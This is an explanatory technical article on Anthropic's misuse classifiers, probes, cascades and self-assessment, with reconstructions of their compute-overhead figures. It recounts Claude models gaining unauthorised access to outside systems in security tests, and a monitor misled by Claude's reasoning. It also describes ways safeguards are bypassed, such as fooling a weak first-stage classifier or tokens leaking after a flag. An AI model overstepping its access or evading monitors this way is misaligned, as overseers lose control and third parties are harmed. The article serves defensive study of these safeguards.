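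The check also relied on the text stopping as soon as a score crossed the threshold, which did not always happen. During the contest to attack the prototype system, one participant's report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers then discovered that an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. That is roughly 100 English words, or a fifth of an average reply, and could easily include several steps of a procedure.

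Sharma and colleagues attribute this result to the deployment rather than the classifier, and they do not count it as a universal jailbreak. This is fair in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker would still have got the text. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says it treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. It also says that if the system answers harmful questions while the output classifiers are down, instead of returning errors, this is worse than having a universal jailbreak in circulation.

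### Three systems in one paper

The 2025 paper describes three systems, and its best-known figures do not all come from the same one.

| System | Classifiers built from | Guarded model | Scope | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype system | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | CBRN weapons | People attacked it for more than 3,000 hours |
| Improved broad system | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN weapons | A sample of the prompts written to attack the prototype |
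| Chemical-weapons system | Claude 3.5 Haiku, base version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Chemical weapons only | 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts |

The prototype system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. For the improved broad system, Sharma and colleagues kept the wide scope but used a smaller model and better training methods, which cut the false-positive rate to about 1.74%. The chemical-weapons system applied the same methods to a much narrower subject. The headline figures of 0.38% for refusals and 23.7% for compute come from this system.

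The participants who spent 3,000 hours on attacks targeted the prototype, not the system with the low compute overhead and refusal rate. The paper's abstract gives the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% close together, so a quick reader could easily conclude that one system achieved both. The narrower scope probably also accounts for some of the fall in refusals, because a classifier that looks only for chemical weapons is less likely to block a virologist or a nuclear engineer.

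The improved broad system comes closest to combining wide scope with acceptable compute overhead and refusal rates, but the evidence for its robustness is weaker. The main text reports a lower attack success rate than the prototype's, while an appendix describes the two as equally robust. The attackers had also written their prompts to beat the prototype. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not fully represent how the improved system would perform, because nobody had targeted it.

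Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 used questions about chemical weapons, so it tested classifiers with the narrower scope. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether these were the same classifiers that produced the 0.38% and 23.7% figures.

According to the May 2025 safeguards report, the classifiers that Anthropic later put into production were smaller than those in the public demonstration and had a lower target for false positives, so the company warned that they might be less robust. However, the version it was preparing for release blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks.

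## How later systems screen conversations more cheaply

The 2025 design judged prompts and replies separately, so it could miss a prompt and reply that looked harmless alone but were harmful together. In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues first fixed this weakness, which made the safeguard use more compute, and then found several ways to greatly reduce that compute.

### Exchange classifiers

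The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the guarded model writes, using everything before each batch as context. Caching the classifier's earlier work on the prompt avoids processing it again for every batch. An exchange classifier could also run alongside an output classifier, but the team chose the simpler option of using it alone.

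The researchers compared the exchange classifier with their previous system, which used Claude Haiku 3.5 to classify inputs and a smaller internal model to classify outputs. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt with the exchange classifier. It used about 50% more compute because it was also built on Haiku 3.5, which is larger than the model that had previously processed the outputs.

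That increase is bigger than the length of the replies would suggest. In the 2025 paper's traffic sample, prompts were about 30 times as long as replies. If every token took the same compute to check, using the larger model for replies would add at most about 3%. Reply tokens probably take much more compute to check, since a model can process a whole prompt at once but needs a separate pass for each batch of a reply. Cunningham and colleagues do not break down the 50%.

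### Cascades

To reduce compute, the team built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first, an internal model, screens every conversation. It is about a third the size of the second and uses about a third of the compute. The second, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, checks only the conversations that the first flags, about 10% of traffic.

In the post on re-use, Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for what such a system costs per conversation:

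total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ and C₂ are the compute used by the two stages, and f is the share of harmless conversations that go on to the second. If the Haiku 4.5 classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the 2026 cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, which matches the share reported in the 2026 paper. Newer models and more efficient software also reduced compute, and the whole cascade used less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier built from Haiku 3.5.

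The first stage can flag many conversations because a flagged conversation goes to the second stage instead of being refused. Suppose the second stage, used alone, would block 100 out of 100,000 harmless conversations. The cascade blocks only what both stages flag, so it can't block more than those 100. If the first stage flags 10,000 harmless conversations, at least 9,900 of them still get answers, perhaps after a short delay.

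If the first stage could refuse users directly, the operator would have to raise its threshold until it flagged about 100 harmless conversations instead of 10,000, and it would miss many more attacks. In the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues could set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. Extra flags also add fairly little compute. Doubling the share of traffic passed on, from 10% to 20%, would raise compute from 0.43 to 0.53 units. The cascade would save compute until the first stage passed on two-thirds of all traffic.

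The disadvantage is that the second stage never checks an attack that the first stage misses. As Cunningham and colleagues warn in the post on re-use, an attacker who makes the weaker model confident that a prompt is safe bypasses the stronger one.

Anthropic has used the same arrangement on a much larger scale to search old records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. To look for more cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, just under 2%. The search found the four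 known incidents again and no others as severe. This is mildly reassuring about the first scan, but four cases are too few to show how much it misses.

### Reusing the guarded model's work

Even a small classifier has to process the whole conversation, which the guarded model has already processed. In their 2025 post on re-use, Cunningham and colleagues explored whether a safeguard can reuse the model's computation. They studied only prompts because a prompt classifier and the guarded model process the same text, so they can share computation, and because prompts account for the vast majority of tokens.

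One method was the linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. The team tried three versions:

- The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, which needed about 0.6% of the guarded model's compute. In a long prompt, a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average.
- The moving-average probe scores every token, smooths the scores and takes the highest smoothed value.
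- The suffix probe adds a question about biological weapons to the end of the prompt and uses only the activations at the last token.

The second and third versions performed somewhat better than a separate classifier about 2% of the guarded model's size, but worse than one about 9% of its size. The moving-average probe adds almost no compute, while the suffix probe requires the guarded model to process the extra question.

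The other method was to retrain a copy of the guarded model's last layer as a classifier. The copy takes its input from the guarded model's earlier layers, so the guarded model does not change. One retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier about 25% the size of the guarded model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain, which suggests that the activations near the end of the model already contain most of the information used for classification.

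The team also tried each low-compute method as the first stage of a cascade, before the largest model. The moving-average probe and the single retrained layer did best, cutting compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. When the total overhead had to stay below 5% of the largest model's compute, the probe was the best first stage. This may be why the 2026 team chose a probe, though they don't say so.

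Some of these two-stage systems did slightly better than the largest model alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage cleared many conversations that the second would have wrongly flagged, but few real attacks.

None of the attacks in the study targeted these detectors. Some came from people who had been attacking Claude 3.5 models, while the probes used activations from a Claude 3 Sonnet model. Cunningham and colleagues say that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. In its summary of the 2026 paper, Anthropic argues instead that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. Later red-teaming tested a probe together with a separate classifier, so it doesn't show how well a probe alone would resist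 attack.

### How the 2026 probe scores a reply

For the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whole exchanges as the model writes. At each token t, they join the activations from all of the model's layers into one long list, ψ_t, and compute:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t)

W contains one weight for every activation, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. Its input, z_t, is called a logit. The calculation is the same as in the 2025 output classifier's value head, except that the activations come from the guarded model rather than a second model. With all layers included, about 1.4% of the attacks in a fixed test set succeeded. Using fewer layers consistently gave worse results.

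To show how cheap a probe is, the researchers count operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. Each activation requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token.

The separate classifier used for comparison is the smaller Gemma 3 4B. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so this 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations per token. The probe takes about 21,000 times less arithmetic. Even if both dimensions of the larger model were doubled, the probe would still take more than 5,000 times less, so the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values.

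Probes require memory as well as computation, because activations take up a lot of space. While training their probes, the team found that moving saved activations between fast and slow memory took far longer than computing them again. They therefore recomputed the activations during training and trained several versions of the probe on them at once. A deployed probe avoids most of this problem because it can use the activations as soon as the guarded model produces them.

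#### Averaging over 16 tokens

A probe that scores every token separately is prone to false alarms, since a single odd token can push the score over the threshold. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, roughly a dozen English words:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token in a harmless reply has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −4, then without averaging, that token would score 0.9997 and the classifier would stop the reply. The average logit is −3.25, which gives a score of only 0.04. If all 16 tokens had a logit of 2, the average would be 2 and the score 0.88, so moderate but steady evidence counts for more than a single high logit. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best. Much longer ones did worse, probably because they dilute short harmful passages.

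#### The softmax-weighted loss

The researchers also changed the training loss. As in 2025, each exchange has a single label, y, so an ordinary loss penalises the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. The new loss gives each position a weight, w_t, which depends on how harmful the probe currently considers that position:

L = Σ w_t × L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), summed over t = 16 to T

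w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), with the sum over all positions s from 16 to T

L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, as before, and T is the length of the exchange. The weights come from the softmax function, which makes them positive and add up to 1. The temperature, τ, controls how unequal they are. A very low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the position with the highest logit, and a very high one weights all positions equally. The team used τ = 1, so raising a logit by 1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7.

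Consider two invented exchanges, each with only three positions. In both, the averaged logits are −4, −4 and 3, so the probe gives low scores at first and then a high one. The first exchange really does become harmful at the third position, while the second is harmless throughout:

| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful from the third position | 2.70 | 0.06 |
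| Harmless, with a false alarm at the third position | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The probe scored the harmful exchange perfectly, but equal weights give it a large loss for scoring the harmless opening as harmless. With softmax weights, the first two positions have a combined weight of about 0.2%, so they barely affect the loss. In the harmless exchange, the false alarm gets almost all the weight, and the loss is about three times as large as with equal weights. Like the running maximum, this reflects how serious a false alarm is in a streamed reply.

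With softmax weights, training on two exchanges that share a harmless opening no longer pulls the opening's score towards 0.5. The probe can score the opening as harmless in both exchanges and raise the score only where they diverge. It also can't reduce its loss by scoring everything as harmless, because if all three logits in the harmful exchange were −4, each position would have a weight of one-third and the loss would be 4.02.

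Cunningham and colleagues point out that weighting positions by the absolute value of the logit would not work, because a confident "harmless" score in the opening would carry a large weight, and the probe would again be penalized for a correct score.

In their tests, the probe did worst with neither averaging nor softmax weighting. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The new loss also did better than the running maximum from the 2025 paper, even when they phased in the maximum gradually.

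#### The moving average in deployment

When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window:

m_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × m_(t−1)

Each new average is a mixture of the latest logit and the previous average, so the server stores only one number per conversation, whereas a sliding window requires the last 16 logits. The 2026 paper doesn't give the value of α. In the post on re-use, Cunningham and colleagues used 0.5, with scores in place of logits, but that average depends mostly on the last two or three tokens. An average that goes back about as far as a 16-token window would need an α of about 0.12.

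The 2026 team did not try training the probe with the moving average, because the window already worked well. They tested the probe with the moving average, so their results include any harm from the difference between training and testing.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with the two classifiers from their cascade on about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more benign scientific requests. A probe that could block users by itself would probably refuse many legitimate requests from chemists, so it makes more sense as a first stage.

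This is the role it has in the final, production-grade system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe monitors every exchange while Claude writes. When its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Some invented values show how the formula works:

| Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final logit | Final score |
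|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.45 | 0.92 |
| 6 | −2 | 2.40 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the probe's score is slightly raised, but the classifier's low score keeps the final score low. In the last row, the classifier's score is low, but the probe's score is high enough to make the final score high anyway. This could not happen in the earlier cascade, where the second stage alone determined the final decision. The 2025 post on re-use had already suggested including the first stage's score in the second stage's decision.

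Combining two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. The researchers measured this with the Spearman rank correlation, which shows how similarly two detectors rank the same exchanges by suspiciousness. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier than between the two separate classifiers, so an attack that fooled one detector in the first pair was less likely to fool the other. All three detectors learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses the guarded model's own activations. In the tests, the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through fewer attacks than the two separate classifiers together, although the second pair uses more compute.

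These results slightly overstate performance, because the team chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks it reported results on. When the probe was paired with the Haiku 4.5 classifier, equal weights did almost as well, so the effect is probably small. A detector that tends to produce larger logits has more effect on the final score, so weights of 0.55 and 0.45 don't necessarily give the two detectors almost equal influence.

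In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that reached it. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system needs about 5.5% of the compute required to run the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade.

In the offline tests, a similar combination was more robust than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute, which implies that the probe escalated only about 1% of exchanges. Anthropic may have chosen a higher escalation rate in production to leave a margin for unfamiliar attacks.

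### Self-assessment

Self-assessment goes further in re-using the guarded model's work by having the model write the verdict. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude then states whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, what priority it should have for human review and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

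The assessment needs little extra computation because it reuses the KV cache, where a language model stores its intermediate results for every token so that it can write the next one without processing the whole text again. When Claude finishes a reply, the cache already covers the entire conversation. The model then only has to process the short instruction and write a few tokens, while a separate classifier would have to process the conversation from the beginning. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the added computation is under 2% on production traffic, that users don't see the assessment, and that it doesn't remain in the conversation.

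The same article describes two stages of training. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full safety rules to write example assessments for Claude to imitate. The training loss covered only the assessments, so Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful requests or the replies to them. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, identifying and classifying violations correctly, reporting refusals accurately and giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

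At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of all the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of those it rated high priority. The conversations that self-assessment missed were mostly less serious.

Self-assessment also works better in larger models. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, the model still caught nearly as many cases of the missing kind. These results fit the argument in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so developers could use more powerful models to find subtle cases. A linear probe is much less able to recognise kinds of harm absent from its training data.

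#### Detecting misuse after the reply

Self-assessment begins when the reply is complete, so it normally can't prevent the first harmful answer. That would be a serious weakness for questions about making nerve agents and similar subjects, which the production-grade classifiers cover. It matters less for a fraud scheme that needs thousands of messages, because Anthropic can close the account partway through.

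According to 凤凰网, self-assessment performed poorly when the researchers tested it as a live block, lowering the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. The article explains that attackers can see at once from a block which wording caused the problem, so they can keep changing it until something gets through. They can't learn this from a silent flag.

Monitoring after the reply can also combine evidence from many conversations. According to the article, the system groups flags by organisation each night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. Suppose an account needed three flags in a day to be sent for review. A harmless user with 20 conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, would reach three flags about once in 1,000 days. Someone with five harmful conversations in a day, each with a 78% chance of being flagged, would reach three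 about 93% of the time.

The real gap is probably smaller, because false flags are not independent. A toxicologist who triggers one will probably trigger more the same day. 凤凰网 reports that an operator can reduce false flags for authorised security testers by adding a note to the assessment instruction naming the software they may attack. Claude then accepts work on that software but still flags attacks on anything else.

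Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In another case, in September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

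#### The objection that the model judges itself

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, Andrew O'Shei (2026), who teaches mobile software development, objects that self-assessment relies on the same model that produced the answer. A jailbreak that got Claude to help is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it, and may influence the assessment too. O'Shei contrasts this with small moderation models, which understand less but are isolated from whatever influenced the main model.

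The poor result as a live block partly supports this objection. Most of the attacks that got past Claude's safety training also got past its assessment, though this may be partly because the attackers tried repeatedly. The 78% and 94% figures don't refute the objection, because they cover flagged conversations in general, and most of these may not have involved a sophisticated jailbreak.

A model may also be able to recognise misuse after helping with it, because answering a request and classifying it are different tasks, and Claude has had specific training in the second. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes frontier models as lacking "metacognitive coherence", which roughly means that they will answer some requests that they would call harmful if asked. Self-assessment makes use of this inconsistency. The paper suggests that simple additions, such as asking the models whether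 a request is harmful, could make misuse detection much more robust for some of them.

A separate monitor is not fully independent either if it processes the same persuasive text. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026), a blog post on software testing, describes a result from Anthropic's investigation of the four security incidents. A monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it received Claude's reasoning along with them, and about 50% when it received only the actions and their results. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat real systems as part of a simulation. The monitor was checking for misconduct by Claude, not by a user, but a jailbreak could mislead a misuse classifier in a similar way. Removing the misleading text may therefore help more than using a different model, but self-assessment can't remove it because it depends on having the whole conversation in the cache.

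The objection is more serious if the model is untrustworthy. 凤凰网 notes that a future model capable of deceiving users in its answers could also lie in its assessments. Self-assessment also misses what the stronger model used to train it misses. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with controls that the model can't bypass through its answers. Anthropic already does something similar. It uses self-assessment as an additional layer and has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

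## How the compute overhead figures are calculated

Anthropic has published three prominent figures for the compute its classifiers use: 23.7% for the chemical-weapons system in 2025, then a 40-fold reduction and "roughly 1%" for the production-grade system in 2026. The 23.7% is relative to the compute used by the guarded model, while the 40-fold reduction is relative to another classifier system. Anthropic has not explained how it arrived at the 1%. Outsiders can recalculate the first two figures from public numbers and test the third.

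### Rebuilding the 23.7%

Sharma and colleagues describe their method in an appendix. They took a random sample of 1,000 prompts and replies from Claude.ai and counted the tokens. The average input was 19,322.88 tokens and the average output was 607.22. They then multiplied the tokens each model would handle by the prices Anthropic charges developers, and divided the classifiers' total cost by the guarded model's.

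Developers pay less for input tokens, which a model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. In Anthropic's October 2025 price list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the base model for both classifiers, costs $0.80 and $4. The input classifier reads the prompt and writes a single token, while the output classifier reads the reply and writes no tokens because its value head produces a score directly.

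| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | 19,322.88 | 607.22 | 6.708 cents |
| Input classifier | 19,322.88 | 1 | 1.546 cents |
| Output classifier | 607.22 | 0 | 0.049 cents |

The two classifiers together cost 1.595 cents, or 23.78% of the guarded model's cost. The published figure is 23.7%, so this is almost certainly how it was calculated, perhaps with the last digit cut off instead of rounded. The input classifier accounts for 97% of the classifiers' cost.

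The 23.7% is therefore a ratio of list prices, not a measurement of hardware use. Sharma and colleagues present it as an estimate of "inference overhead" (inference means running a trained model). Later descriptions are less precise. Anthropic's summary of the 2026 paper states that the first classifiers "increased compute costs by 23.7%", and in the paper itself Cunningham and colleagues describe the figure as a 23% computational overhead.

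By the same method, the prototype system used about 89% as much compute as the model it guarded, because both of its classifiers were as large as that model. Switching from Sonnet to Haiku accounts for the entire drop from 89% to 24%. Sharma and colleagues also compared their classifiers with ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet models given only written instructions. These also come to about 89%, or 100% if they write out their reasoning before each verdict.

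### List prices and compute

A ratio of prices equals a ratio of compute only if Anthropic earns the same margin on both models. If running Sonnet costs the company half of what it charges and running Haiku costs a quarter, the true overhead would be about 12%. With the two margins swapped, it would be about 48%.

There is good reason to doubt that Claude 3.5 Haiku's price followed its running costs. The model went on sale in November 2024 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, four times the price of its predecessor. Willison and TechRadar's *Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Haiku AI model is 4 times more expensive* both report Anthropic's explanation that it had raised the model's price "to reflect its increase in intelligence". A month later Anthropic cut the prices to $0.80 and $4, a change announced in *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon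 Bedrock* (2024).

At the launch price, the classifiers would have cost 29.7% as much as the guarded model. The price cut shortly before the paper lowered the overhead by six percentage points, though the classifiers had not changed. A version of Haiku that ran up to 60% faster on Amazon's Trainium2 chips kept the launch price of $1 and $5, and Anthropic suggested using it for real-time content moderation. An operator who chose that version to reduce delay would therefore still have an overhead of 29.7%.

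Newer prices give much lower percentages for the same design. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. If a developer rebuilt the 2025 design with Haiku 5.5 and the token counts stayed the same, the classifiers would cost 4.5% as much as Sonnet 5.5 or 1.1% as much as Fable 5.2. Some of the fall from 23.7% surely reflects more efficient models, and some may reflect pricing strategy.

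These low figures depend on prompt length, because Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. For a prompt of 150,000 tokens, the overhead on Sonnet 5.5 would be about 25%, similar to the 2025 figure.

### How the 2025 assumptions affect the result

With N input tokens and M output tokens, the 2025 calculation is

overhead = (0.80 × (N + M) + 4) / (3N + 15M)

The 4 is the price of the input classifier's single output token, in millionths of a dollar. The result depends heavily on the mix of input and output:

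| Input tokens | Output tokens | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 10.7% |
| 19,323 | 607 | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 600 | 26.0% |

For very long prompts, the overhead approaches 26.7%, which is $0.80 divided by $3. For very long replies, it approaches 5.3%, because generating reply tokens with the guarded model costs $15 per million and reading them with the output classifier costs $0.80 per million.

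An average input of 19,323 tokens is about 14,500 English words. Few people type that much, so most of it is probably earlier conversation, attached documents and standing instructions. A few very long prompts may also raise the average. The average still works for estimating the total bill, because the prices in this calculation are proportional to length, but the overhead for a single short question is closer to 11%.

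A sample of 1,000 requests is small given how much input length varies, but an error in the average length would have little effect on the overhead. The overhead would be 21.6% if the true average were half the sample average, and 25.1% if it were double.

Sharma and colleagues also assumed, "for simplicity", that the output classifier reads each reply once, after the guarded model has finished it. The classifier they describe actually scores the reply while it is being generated. Processing tokens one by one is much like generating them, so the price of output tokens may be a better estimate of the cost. At $4 per million tokens instead of $0.80, the output classifier costs five times as much and the total overhead rises to 26.7%.

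Under this assumption, the mix of input and output tokens has almost no effect on the overhead, because Haiku's input and output prices are each 26.7% of Sonnet's. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens then has an overhead of 26.7% rather than 10.7%. The simplification therefore partly explains the low figures for short prompts.

The team counted the classifier's own instructions as free because a server can cache them. This makes little difference to the 23.7%, since reading from a cache costs a tenth of the normal input price and 1,000 tokens of instructions would add only about 0.1 percentage points. The assumption lowers the calculated cost more for one of the rival systems, a Sonnet classifier with 32 worked examples in its instructions, because the team gave it the same input cost as a classifier with no examples.

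Caching the conversation itself could matter much more. Suppose that 90% of the average prompt repeats text the guarded model has already processed, and that Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual price for that text. If the classifiers have also cached it, the overhead falls to 17%. If they have to process the whole prompt at full price, the overhead rises to 79%. Sharma and colleagues assumed efficient classifiers that use prompt caching, which is closer to the first case.

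### Rebuilding the 2026 figures

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports the "relative compute overhead" of four systems as a percentage of the compute that the last-generation classifiers used. The last-generation system is therefore at 100%, the exchange classifier at 150%, the cascade at 27.8% and the production-grade system at 3.5%. The 3.5% figure does not mean that the classifiers add 3.5% to the compute needed to run Claude.

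The cascade figure follows from the exchange classifier's, because the paper gives a 5.4-fold reduction and 150 divided by 5.4 is 27.8. The rest takes a little algebra. Let S be the compute that the Haiku 4.5 classifier would need to check all traffic. The cascade's first stage costs about a third as much and passes on about 10% of traffic, so

S/3 + 0.10 × S = 27.8

S = 64.2

The first stage then costs 21.4 and the second 6.4. In the production-grade system, a linear probe replaces the first stage and passes on 5.5% of traffic:

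0.055 × 64.2 = 3.5

This matches the published figure without any allowance for the probe, so the team evidently treated the probe's compute as zero. That is reasonable for this calculation, since the probe in the researchers' Gemma example adds only about 0.0007% to the guarded model's own operations. In the earlier post on re-use, Cunningham and colleagues assigned their probes a nominal 0.1% of the guarded model's compute but warned that the value was only illustrative.

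*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of monitoring methods, calculates overhead the same way. It counts only the extra operations that monitoring requires and excludes the computation of the guarded model's activations, since the model already produces them when it writes the reply.

Probes have this compute advantage only when they monitor the model they were built on. When the study's researchers tested probes on text from other models, they first had to run that text through the probe's own model, so the advantage did not directly apply.

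#### A mismatch in the published numbers

One published number does not fit this reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues write that the updated second-stage classifier "alone yields a 3x reduction" from the exchange classifier. A third of 150 would make S 50, not 64, and the resulting compute figures would be 21.7 for the cascade and 2.75 for the production-grade system.

The numbers are roughly consistent if suspicious exchanges are longer than average. If checking an escalated exchange takes 28% more compute than checking a typical one, and S is 50, the second stage's compute is 6.4 in the cascade and 3.5 in the production-grade system, as before. But the cascade's first stage would then have to use 43% as much compute as the second, which is high for a figure given as "approximately one-third". Rounding or a different way of measuring may explain the remaining difference. The uncertainty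 is modest, since the final figure stays between about 2.75 and 3.5 either way.

#### Prices do not explain the 2026 figures

The 2026 comparison cannot be based on list prices, at least not with the token counts from 2025. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, 25% more than Haiku 3.5, but in the reconstruction above, the Haiku 4.5 classifier uses 57% less compute than the exchange classifier built from Haiku 3.5. List prices would not reflect the savings from more efficient models and software.

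The 50% increase from the last-generation system to the exchange classifier also suggests that the team measured or modelled something closer to actual compute use than list prices. List prices would put the increase at no more than about 16%, even if reading each reply token cost as much as writing one. The team does not define the unit, so nobody outside can convert 3.5 directly into a share of the guarded model's compute.

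### Three baselines for one system

The reduction that the production-grade system achieved depends on what one compares it with:

| Compared with | Relative compute | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier built from Haiku 3.5 | 150 | 43 times |
| Last-generation system | 100 | 29 times |
| Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic | 64 | 18 times |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8 times |

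The largest of these figures is in the abstract of the 2026 paper, which reports a 40-fold reduction "compared to our baseline exchange classifier". This is accurate, but the exchange classifier itself used 50% more compute than the system it replaced. Anthropic's reduction in compute since the previous generation is 29-fold.

Part of the saving comes from the newer model and pipeline, not from the cascade or the probe. In the drop from 150 to 3.5, the newer model and pipeline cut compute by a factor of 2.3, adding a lightweight first stage cut it by another factor of 2.3, and replacing that first stage with a probe cut it by a factor of 7.9. Another developer who copied the design but already had an efficient classifier could expect about an 18-fold reduction, provided that its probe was as selective as Anthropic's.

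Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses another baseline, the Gemini 2.5 Flash model alone. It reports that a probe backed by Flash uses about a fiftieth as much compute. This comparison is closer in method to the 18-fold one than to the 40-fold one, but the traffic and the models differ too much to rank the two systems.

### Testing "roughly 1%"

The production-grade system's overhead as a share of the guarded model's compute would be the most useful figure to an outsider. Anthropic states in its summary that the system adds "roughly 1% compute overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", but does not explain how it calculated this figure.

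One way to estimate the production-grade system's overhead is to apply the 2025 method. At October 2025 prices, Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so an average request from the 2025 sample costs 33.5 cents. Having Haiku 4.5 read the same exchange costs 2.0 cents, or 5.9% of that. The production-grade system sends only 5.5% of exchanges to Haiku, so the estimated overhead is about 0.3% (5.5% of 5.9%).

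A different mix of long and short messages does not close the gap. For extremely long prompts, the overhead rises to $1/$15 × 5.5%, which is still only 0.37%. Other changes to the calculation do get close to 1%:

| Calculation | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Opus 4, list prices, 2025 token counts | 0.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, list prices, 2025 token counts | 1.6% |
| Opus 4, with 90% of each prompt cached for Opus but not for Haiku | 1.1% |
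| 3.5% of the 2025 overhead of 23.7% | 0.8% |

Caching is a plausible explanation. Opus would process a long conversation turn by turn and keep most of it in its cache, while the Haiku classifier might not receive the conversation until the probe escalated it, and would then have to process it from the start. Escalated exchanges could also take about three times as much compute to check as average ones, or the probe could escalate more of Opus 4's traffic than the 5.5% figure, which comes from Sonnet 4.5.

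The last calculation in the table may be the simplest explanation, since 0.8% rounds to 1%. But the result would not strictly be a figure for Opus 4, because the 23.7% comes from classifiers guarding a Sonnet model.

Anthropic may instead have estimated compute directly. In that case, the 1% and the 3.5 together imply that the last-generation system would have added about 29% to the compute of Opus 4. At list prices, it would have added only about 5%. Both can be true if Opus 4's price was far higher, relative to the compute it needed, than Haiku's. The 29% is imprecise because "roughly 1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the older system between 14% and 43%.

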